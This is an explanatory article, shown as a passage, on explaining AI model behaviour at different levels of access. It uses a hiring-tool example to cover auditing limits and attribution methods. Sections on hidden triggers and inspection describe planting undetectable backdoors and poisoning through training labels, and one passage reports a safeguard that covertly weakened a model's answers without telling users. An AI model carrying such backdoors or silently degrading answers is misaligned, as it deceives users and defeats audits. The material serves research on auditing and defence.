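# Explaining an AI model's behaviour with and without access to its weights

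## Kinds of access and kinds of explanation

Explaining an AI model's behaviour means saying why the model produced a particular output, or why it tends to produce outputs of a certain sort. Researchers call the field interpretability or explainability. Much of their recent work concerns large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. These models continue whatever text they receive by computing a probability for each possible next word or word piece. How far an explanation can go depends partly on how much access the person seeking it has to the model. Many commercial models run only on their providers' servers, and customers send text in and read text back. Harbison and Goel (2026) point out in *LEX-EC* that methods that inspect a model's internals do not apply to such models, so the remaining options are to change the input, estimate how much each part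 of it contributed, and test behaviour.

Suppose that a company receives several thousand job applications a month. It sends each one, with a job description, to a commercial language model through an API, a paid interface over the network, and asks the model to answer "invite" or "reject". One applicant is rejected and asks why. The case is plausible, since Harbison and Goel note that hiring, among other fields, increasingly uses personality traits that language models infer from a person's writing. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), people harmed by an automated decision in the European Union may have a right to an explanation, and what the explanation reveals may entitle them to a remedy.

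### Levels of access

The model behind the API is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed order of the calculations, determine what the model computes, and they stay the same from one application to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a particular application, so they vary with the input. Anyone who has the weights can also calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a number in the chain changed slightly.

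Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing and added two of their own.

| Access | What it allows | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs, nothing more | Submitting altered applications and comparing the verdicts |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Seeing whether "reject" had a probability of 52% or 99% |
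| De facto white-box | Running any analysis on the model indirectly, without being able to copy the weights | Tracing the activations for one application through software that the provider hosts |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to modify the model | The same tracing, with a copy of the weights in hand |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer made and deployed the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Reading whether the developer ever tested the model on job applications, and what it found |

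Outside-the-box access is a different kind of access from white-box access, not a step up from it. A person with the complete training data but no way to query the model could not test a single application. The usefulness of outside-the-box access also varies a lot, since an outsider learns much less from a short public summary than from the full records of training and testing.

Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) count the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs as observable behaviour, whereas Casper and colleagues class them as internal information. The second, stricter definition of black-box access is more useful here because a provider can return text and withhold the probabilities.

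In the hiring case, the rejected applicant has less than black-box access because she has seen only one verdict on one input. The company has black-box access to the model and knows the instructions it gave the model. The provider has the weights and the development records but may know nothing about how the company uses the answers. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous outside audit.

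### The model and the system around it

An API returns the output of a system, and the model is only one part of that system. Of the safeguards OpenAI listed for Astra in September 2026, only the trained refusals are in the model's weights. The others are system-level classifiers and detection that runs offline afterwards.

A model's behaviour can also depend on hidden instructions. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that he asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right one. When he added his own instruction to speak French, he got the right date in French. Weights fixed in training cannot contain today's date, so the model must have received some text he had not written along with his question, and his own instruction had not replaced it.

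The system being tested also depends on how the user reaches it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which Willison quotes in *GPT-5* (2025), describes a router in the ChatGPT application that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the type of conversation and its difficulty. API customers picked a model themselves. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, some API models also have different automated safeguards from those in Codex, the company's coding tool. If an applicant pasted her CV into a chat application to find out how a hiring tool had judged it, she would be testing a different system.

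Filters can even change which model answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers may decline a request and that a customer can have another model take it over automatically. It warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the biology classifier, so a microbiologist's CV might go to a different model from everyone else's. The response names the model that answered, so a company could find this out later if it had kept the full response rather than only "reject".

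Sometimes a response carries no sign that a safeguard has changed it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model launched with a safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, and after protests it said it would make the safeguard visible. A hiring tool would rarely have triggered that filter. But users learned of it from a paragraph in a 319-page system card, which is outside-the-box information, and a person who had only the answers would have had to guess that something was weakening them. The reason a hiring tool rejects an applicant may likewise lie outside the model, and Casper and colleagues point out that a tester with only query access cannot study input and output filters separately from the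 rest of the system.

### Three things "why" can mean

The applicant may want to know which parts of her application made the difference. Suppose the model rejects her CV, which shows a two-year gap in employment, but returns "invite" when the gap is filled. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out a precise account of what it means for the gap to be a cause: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, with all other variables held fixed. The definition needs to include probability because a language model can give different answers to the same text. If the model returns "reject" nine times in ten with the gap and three times in ten without it, the gap makes a difference, though nobody can say for certain that it settled her case.

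She may instead want a general rule that predicts the system's decisions. For example, the system might reject applicants with gaps of more than a year unless the cover letter explains them. Such a rule also covers future applicants, and a few new applications could show it to be false.

Or she may want to know what process inside the model led from her CV to the verdict. The gap could have counted against her because the network in effect added up her years of experience and the total fell short of what the post required, or because the training text associates gaps with unreliable people. The gap made the difference in both cases, but a court might see them very differently.

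The questions of which inputs made the difference and which rule predicts the verdicts are by definition only about inputs and outputs, so querying the model provides the right kind of evidence for answering them, though not always enough. The question of what process produced the verdicts is by definition about the model's internals, and the model's behaviour provides only indirect evidence about those.

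The literature does not always distinguish the rule that predicts a model's behaviour from the internal process that produces it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides explanations into local ones, which justify a specific output, and global ones, which it also calls mechanistic. This groups the rule with the mechanism, although a person can know the rule without knowing the mechanism. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use a stricter definition. They reserve the term mechanistic interpretability for explanations that concern the neural network rather than the system around it, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal process from end to end, and make predictions that could fail. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a looser definition, which requires only finding causal mechanisms among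 the model's intermediate representations that explain part of the path from input to output.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Suppose the hiring tool also gives the applicant's lack of leadership experience as its reason. The reason is plausible, because her CV shows none. It is unfaithful if adding leadership experience never changes the verdict but filling the employment gap does. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation convinces the judge but misstates what drove the prediction, that may be the worst outcome, since the judge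 will act on it.

People cannot check an explanation's faithfulness by reading it and judging whether it makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

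Asking a model for its reasons can also change the answer they are meant to explain. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices studied.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness can't be achieved. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and won't match what the model does on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks or kinds of input. An account of the hiring tool might be faithful for engineers' applications but much less so for nurses'.

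### Whether a theory of behaviour is an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether an accurate account of what a system does, and under which conditions, is enough to explain it. Experimental psychologists have long studied behaviour in terms of stimulus and response, and some AI researchers want to apply that approach to AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, traces the idea to a 2019 proposal by Rahwan and colleagues for a science of "machine behaviour". Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call for studying AI agents through systematic observation and perturbation, as researchers do with humans and animals.

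Holtzman and Tan make the most direct case for explaining models through prompting. They regard language models as something like a new organism, trained rather than programmed, and prompting as a behavioural science of that organism, provided that the experimenter makes claims that could turn out false. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and how the hardware carries out that procedure. They argue that prompting is strongest at explaining what a model computes and why. Their best example concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that a language model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with others. The result can be used to predict new failures and suggests a cause in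 the training data, even though the researchers never looked inside the model.

Holtzman and Tan add that the only completely faithful explanation of an output is the entire computation that produced it, and that everyone agrees this explanation would be useless.

Millière and Buckner take the opposing view that a mechanism explains a phenomenon by revealing the parts and interactions that bring it about, while a regularity, however dependable, only describes the phenomenon again. Similarly, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to give a step-by-step causal chain "rather than statistical correlations or general laws". By that standard, the rule about employment gaps could be right every time and still not be a mechanistic explanation. Millière and Buckner worry that quite different processes can produce the same answers. Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early language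 model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard tests of whether one person can recognise another's false belief. Ullman then made small changes to the test items, and performance fell sharply, which suggests that the model may have been drawing on familiar test material.

That episode supports both sides. Ullman exposed the weakness by asking better questions, without needing the weights. But he warned that a model that passed every variation might still be doing something different from what a child does, because the tests rest on assumptions about human minds.

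The positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Millière and Buckner agree that a complete mathematical description of a language model would explain nothing by itself, and Holtzman and Tan call the two approaches complementary. Cherep and colleagues conclude from the history of behaviourism that attending only to inputs and outputs limits understanding. The argument that full faithfulness is useless is also weaker than it seems, because an account of the mechanism need not list every multiplication. *Mechanistic?* points to causal abstraction, a theory on which a simpler causal model can be a faithful simplification of the detailed one.

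A complete theory of a model's behaviour would also settle how it reasons if two models made the same predictions if and only if they reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption in much of the work on faithfulness. In practice, nobody observes all of a model's predictions. Two hiring tools can agree on every application anyone has tried, but for different reasons, and then disagree about the next one. A rejected applicant may not mind, since she can answer her question by filling the gap in her CV and resubmitting it. The company has more reason to care if it means to use the tool on candidates unlike those it has already seen.

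## What queries alone can and cannot prove

A single pair of queries can prove that a behaviour exists. If the hiring tool consistently rejects a CV and consistently invites the same applicant after she fills the gap in it, then the gap matters in at least one case, whatever happens inside the model. It is much harder to prove that a behaviour never occurs. The claim that the tool never rejects anyone because of a foreign-sounding name covers every possible application, and even a million tests would leave nearly all of them untried. Casper and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of black-box audits. Evaluators have to guess which inputs are relevant and can miss failures outside the usual test sets.

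### What a random sample rules out

A tester can still put an upper limit on how often a failure occurs. Suppose the company draws 3,000 applications at random from its records, sends each one twice under different names, counts a failure whenever the verdict changes, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in 3,000 independent applications is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A tool with a higher failure rate would show at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians therefore say that the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

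When a test finds no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of applications drawn, so a ceiling of one in a million would take about three million applications. Even a 0.1% failure rate matters, because a company that handles 3,000 applications a month could pass this test and still have about 36 failures a year.

The ceiling also applies only to the distribution from which the company drew its sample. If microbiologists sent 1% of the applications on record, the sample contains about 30 of theirs, and 30 clean results show only that the failure rate for microbiologists is below about 9.5%. For applicants from a country where the company has never recruited, the test provides no ceiling. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that buys a loan classifier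 from an outside firm. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of customers, but this will miss wrong decisions on rare inputs.

### Hidden triggers

Rare inputs matter most when someone has chosen them on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden condition planted in a model during training. The model misbehaves on inputs that meet the condition and behaves normally on all others. For example, the hiring tool might invite any applicant whose CV contains three particular tokens (words or word pieces in the model's vocabulary) in a row. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years, and 3,000 random guesses would have about three chances in a trillion of including the right one.

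The number applies to blind guessing, and a tester may be able to do better. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase that they think to try. It might also be a writing style or a type of sentence structure, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A great many inputs would then set it off.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved, however, that carefully chosen queries cannot always reveal a backdoor. Their method can add one to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This holds even if the tester can query both versions and choose each question based on earlier answers. A tester who obtains working triggers still cannot make a new one. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the key, and that the tester's computing time stays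 within practical limits (formally, that it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem). Much of the internet's security depends on the first assumption.

### The same answers by different steps

Even when a system has so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all, the answers may not show how the system reaches them. For example, a screening program might check whether a CV has a gap and whether the cover letter explains a gap. It rejects an application when exactly one of these is true, because the gap is then unexplained or the two documents contradict each other. Two programs could apply this rule in different ways and still give the same answers to all four possible inputs.

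Program A looks for a gap without an explanation, then for an explanation without a gap, and rejects the application if it finds either. Program B checks whether the application has a gap or an explanation (or both), and whether it has both. It rejects the application if the first check is true and the second is false.

| Gap in CV | Letter explains a gap | A: gap only | A: explanation only | B: at least one | B: both | Verdict from A and B |
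|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No | Invite |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Invite |

Both programs give the same verdicts on all four possible queries, so no query can tell them apart. Someone with access to their internals could do so easily. Forcing B's "both" check to return no would make B reject an applicant with an explained gap, and A has no such check. Logicians call the programs' pattern of verdicts exclusive or (XOR). *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts 56 different formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT, with at most three levels of nesting.

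In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He uses the example to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

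Philosophers have objected to the argument in several ways. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that nobody need have thought up the replies. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it step by step into an enormous table. The table would then be an optimised version of the original program, and anyone who credited the original with mental states should credit the table with them too. This is a good reply about intelligence, but it does not help anyone infer a mechanism from behaviour, because McDermott's own example contains two programs that give the same answers, one by simulating a mind and the other by looking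 them up.

The more practical objection is the size of the table. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation could take about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ forms, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. That is enough for a claim about the concept of intelligence, but someone explaining an actual model can use facts about the real world. No actual model has room for such a table, so one that converses well on unforeseen topics must be using a more compact method. Behaviour combined with a limit on size can therefore rule out some mechanisms, but it can't distinguish A from B, because both are tiny.

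A and B react identically to every change in an application and follow the same rule, so the ambiguity undermines only one of the three kinds of explanation, the account of the process that led to the verdict. A court could not tell from all four verdicts whether the program had looked for contradictions between documents or just counted facts.

### What the weights add in principle

A person with the weights can run the model on any input, including every query an outsider could make. The weights therefore contain at least as much information about the model as its answers do. They may not be enough to reproduce the behaviour of a deployed system, which can also depend on hidden instructions and filters. A person with the weights can also change an intermediate number in the model's computation and see what happens to the output, which is the kind of test that separates A from B.

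More information need not mean better predictions, though. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, proved a limit on how much an internal signal can improve them. Their setting has five ingredients:

- D is the transcript, the list of queries already made and the answers to them.
- V is whatever explanation the model has given of its own behaviour.
- W is the output of a white-box method, such as a score for each part of the input.
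- X is a new input.
- Y is the model's answer to X, which is either yes or no.

Write A(D, V) for the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y that uses D, V and X, and A(D, V, W) for the accuracy of the best one that also uses W. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reveals about the model's answer to someone who already knows the transcript, the model's explanation and the new input. The gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half that amount. The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore W.

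The proof considers the probability that an ideal forecaster would assign to a "yes", first without W and then with it. W can improve the forecaster's accuracy only by changing this probability, so the gain is no larger than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the average change using the mutual information, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If W carries 0.02 nats of new information about the answer, it can add at most ten percentage points of accuracy. If W carries no new information about the answer, it cannot improve accuracy, even if it shows a lot about the model's inner workings.

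Access to the weights therefore improves prediction only where the transcript and the model's explanation don't provide enough information. Simple arithmetic sometimes gives a tighter limit on the improvement than the theorem. If an ideal predictor could get 98% of new verdicts right from the transcript alone, no internal signal could add more than two percentage points. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the most useful white-box methods added only three to five points when the models gave no explanation or a misleading one.

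The theorem applies only to an ideal predictor, which extracts everything the transcript implies. A human analyst will miss some of it, so a white-box tool could help the analyst notice something already in the answers. The theorem also covers only inputs that nobody has submitted yet. A tester who can send one more query can submit X instead of predicting the verdict. Prediction matters when queries are limited, or when someone has to approve a tool before the applications arrive.

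It also measures only prediction. In the screening example, a tester who has seen all four verdicts can predict every future one. Seeing the program's inner workings would not improve those predictions, but it would show whether the program was A or B.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

An inspector can have all the information about a model and still be unable to extract the relevant part. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a dishonest trainer can follow the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, tamper only with the algorithm's random numbers, and produce a model that no efficient procedure can distinguish from an honest one. This holds even when the inspector has a complete description of the model, including its weights and training data. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still tell them apart, so the obstacle is computation rather than access.

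This second result covers far fewer models than the one about queries. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for random Fourier features, a method that transforms the data with randomly chosen waves before fitting a simple classifier, and for a type of network with one hidden layer. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the second assumes that a faint pattern in noisy data is hard to find. Neither proof covers large language models, but both show that white-box access cannot guarantee in general that an inspector will find a backdoor.

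How a backdoor is installed affects what a defender can recover. Kaneko studied backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned training examples. For such a backdoor, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on the attacker's examples taught the rule to the attacker's model, the same training on similar examples will teach it to the defender's. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

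This does not contradict the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the trainer plants the backdoor through the random numbers. It is also of limited help to an inspector who suspects nothing, because Kaneko considers how to reconstruct a rule, not how to detect that one exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the weights don't supply them. The central step of the proof uses only those examples and the training procedure, so the weights matter less to the proof than the term "white-box defender" suggests.

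### More than one correct mechanism

The remaining difficulty concerns models with nothing hidden in them. Researchers who explain a network's inner workings often look for a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that reproduces a given behaviour, and then work out what each part computes. Méloux and colleagues asked whether this procedure leads to a single answer. They trained a network to compute XOR, using only two hidden layers of three neurons each so that they could list every possible circuit.

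The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The parts of each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in 536 different ways on average. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and searching the network for neurons that carry it out. They tested two algorithms by changing internal values and checking that the network responded as the algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and in more than one place in the network. Looking inside programs A and B would show which algorithm each one runs, because somebody wrote down their steps. A trained network, by these tests, may run several incompatible algorithms.

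The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

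*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) suggests that access to a model's weights may not yield a single explanation of its behaviour. Mahale tested GPT-2 small on working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. He ran a standard circuit-finding library with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and used fixed rules to turn each resulting circuit into the sort of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Just under half of the combinations produced a usable circuit. Among pairs of these circuits, 73% led to different statements, and the median pair shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common located it mainly in the late layers.

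Part of this disagreement arises because some settings select much larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. It also measures something different from the XOR experiment, where every competing explanation scored perfectly on the chosen test. Some of Mahale's settings may find worse circuits, in which case better methods could reduce the disagreement. Circuits of equal size were more consistent than random ones, so they contain some information about the model.

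Some purposes may not require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where two theories posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. An engineer who wants to stop the hiring tool from penalising employment gaps could accept that view and use whichever circuit allows the repair. The pragmatic view would not satisfy a court that wants to know what process led to the tool's verdict. Two experts with full access to the weights could give the court different answers that both pass the field's current tests.

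## Explaining one output by changing the input

Someone with black-box access can find out which parts of the rejected application led to its rejection by submitting altered versions and comparing the verdicts. Researchers often summarise the results as attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Different methods of calculating these scores can give very different results for the same tool.

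All of them require the output to be a number. N is the full set of parts, and v(S) is the tool's output when only the parts in the set S are present. For the hiring tool, v is 1 if the verdict is "reject" and 0 if it is "invite". If the verdict varies from run to run, v can be the share of runs that end in rejection. With a hundred runs, the standard error of that share is at most five percentage points.

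The tester also has to decide what "absent" means. Deleting a job from a CV leaves a gap in the dates, so the test would measure the effect of the gap as well as the missing job. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) points out a similar problem with pronouns. Deleting a sentence about Charlie may make "he" in the next sentence refer to John. Some attributions depend heavily on the baseline, which is the version of the input with every part absent.

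### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes each part of the input in turn and records how far the output falls. The score for part i is v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the full set of parts and v is the model's output for a given set. Scoring n parts takes n + 1 queries, one for the full input and one for each removal.

Suppose the applicant has a two-year gap in their CV (A) and no professional licence (B). One hiring tool rejects anyone with either problem, and another rejects only people with both. The baseline is an applicant with no gap and a licence.

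| Gap (A) | No licence (B) | Tool that rejects for "A or B" | Tool that rejects for "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Invite (0) | Invite (0) |
| Present | Absent | Reject (1) | Invite (0) |
| Absent | Present | Reject (1) | Invite (0) |
| Present | Present | Reject (1) | Reject (1) |

The applicant in the bottom row has a gap and no licence. With the "or" tool, fixing only one of these problems changes nothing, because the other is still enough to get her rejected. Leave-one-out therefore scores each problem 0, although together they are the whole reason for the rejection. It would give the same scores for a tool that rejected everybody. With the "and" tool, fixing either problem gets her an invitation, so each scores 1.

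### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies them to the inputs of a model. Imagine starting from the baseline and adding the parts one at a time in some order, noting how much the output changes as each part arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

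φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain part i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

Two parts can be added in only two orders. For the "or" tool, the gap changes the verdict from 0 to 1 if it is added first, and changes nothing if it is added after the missing licence. Its Shapley value is the average of 1 and 0, which is 1/2, and by symmetry the missing licence also gets 1/2. For the "and" tool, the gap changes nothing if it is added first and changes the verdict from 0 to 1 if it is added second, so the gap and the missing licence again get 1/2 each.

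Shapley values correct the misleading zeros that leave-one-out gave for the "or" tool. But these values are the same for both tools, so they don't show the applicant that she has to fix both problems to pass the "or" tool and only one to pass the "and" tool.

The exact formula requires the output for every possible set of parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ sets. Fifteen sentences would take 32,768 queries, and thirty would take more than a billion, or about 12 days at a thousand queries a second. The two-part example takes only four queries, and the four verdicts show which rule the tool follows, but averaging them loses that information.

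For longer inputs, software estimates the sum from a sample of sets or simplifies it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use a version that removes only combinations of parts close to the part in question, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the input's length.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. It has four steps:

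1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present.

The variable zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. The linear model predicts w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, and the fitting procedure finds the w's that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, usually with a penalty that favours using few parts. Each wᵢ is the attribution for part i.

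The weighting in step 3 can determine the result. If the four applications in the table count equally and there is no penalty, the fitted attributions are 1/2 and 1/2 for both tools, the same as the Shapley values. If the application with both problems fixed is given less and less weight, because it is furthest from the original, the attributions move towards the leave-one-out values, which are 0 and 0 for the "or" tool and 1 and 1 for the "and" tool. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain, Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting turns LIME's regression into an estimate of Shapley values. A user who accepts the software's default weighting may not realise that it affects whether the gap appears to matter.

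LIME normally draws thousands of altered copies however long the input is, which is expensive when each copy requires a paid query. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant that draws perhaps ten copies per part of the input and removes only a few parts from each copy.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that flips the decision, instead of scores. If f is the model and x the original input, the counterfactual is the input x′ closest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). For the "or" tool, the applicant would have to both fill the gap and obtain the licence. For the "and" tool, either change alone is enough, and the two are equally small. The applicant therefore learns what to change, which the Shapley values did not show.

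Anyone with black-box access can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application. It is harder to show that no smaller change would have worked, since that means trying all the smaller ones. Which change is smallest also depends on how size is measured. For example, adding a medical degree to a CV changes only a few words, but earning the degree takes years. If the company tells the applicant only about the licence, she won't learn that filling the gap would also have been enough.

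Algorithmic recourse is the search for changes that would improve a person's outcome. Some researchers look for these changes using attribution scores, assuming that a positive score for a feature means that increasing that feature would raise the output.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this assumption is unsafe for a large family of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, which here may be a set of examples. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients,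 which needs access to the model's gradients.

Suppose two hiring tools score applicants only on years of experience. Both give 0 to someone with no experience, the baseline, and 0.6 to someone with five years. At six years, one tool's score rises to 0.8, while the other's falls to 0.4 because it treats the applicant as overqualified. Since experience is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at five years at 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for both tools. An applicant with five years' experience therefore can't tell from the attribution whether another year would help.

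The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near a given input, and relies only on the attribution. Specificity is the chance of answering "rises" for a model that rises, and sensitivity is the chance of answering "falls" for a model that falls, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Then

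specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score 50% on both, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays the same".

The theorem assumes, first, that the feature varies continuously around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the range is enough. Second, it assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that have either behaviour near the input and consist of two straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this assumption. The proof then adjusts the model's behaviour far from the input to give the attribution any desired value, without changing the behaviour nearby. If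 the user knows that the model is linear, the second assumption fails and all these methods give the right answer.

An attribution near zero is just as risky to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The XOR screening rule, which rejects an application with a gap or an explanation but not both, shows how this inference can be wrong. For an applicant with both, the gap changes the verdict to "reject" if it is added first and back to "invite" if it is added second. These changes of +1 and −1 average to zero, and so do the explanation's, even though removing either one would get the application rejected.

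The theorem covers the worst case, so the models people actually train might behave better. The researchers tested this on five datasets of tables, including one on credit approval, and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and checked whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output responded strongly to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradient methods, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The experiments used small networks and pixel or table features, so they provide little direct evidence about sentences in a language model's prompt.

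The experiments also included a method that worked, which the researchers used to get correct answers for scoring the others. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the input, moved the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and ran the network on each copy. With ten features, this would take 200 runs. On the tables, SHAP averaged over 100 background examples and 500 combinations of features, so it took 50,000 runs to cover all the features of one input.

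Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first define the question and then query the model about it directly. They also proved a guarantee for this approach, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. Suppose a 5% change in the input can move the output by at most five percentage points, and the user wants to detect any movement of more than one point. If only one feature varies, their formula gives a chance above 90% of finding such a movement with five queries. If ten features vary together, the user needs about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

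A language model's output may not change gradually as its input changes, and a single word can reverse a verdict. A hidden trigger is an extreme case. Direct queries are still better for the applicant's question, because she wants to know about particular changes and can submit them. LIME and SHAP can also fail because a developer can deliberately build a model that makes them give misleading explanations.

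### Attribution for generated text

Suppose the company also has the language model briefly summarize each application, and one summary includes the sentence "The candidate has struggled to hold a job." A recruiter wants to know which part of the application led to that sentence. Subtraction worked for verdicts because they could be coded as 0 and 1, but it doesn't work for summaries.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues solve this by keeping the response fixed. Their method, ContextCite, never asks the model to write a new summary. It measures how likely the model would have been to write the original sentence if parts of the application had been missing:

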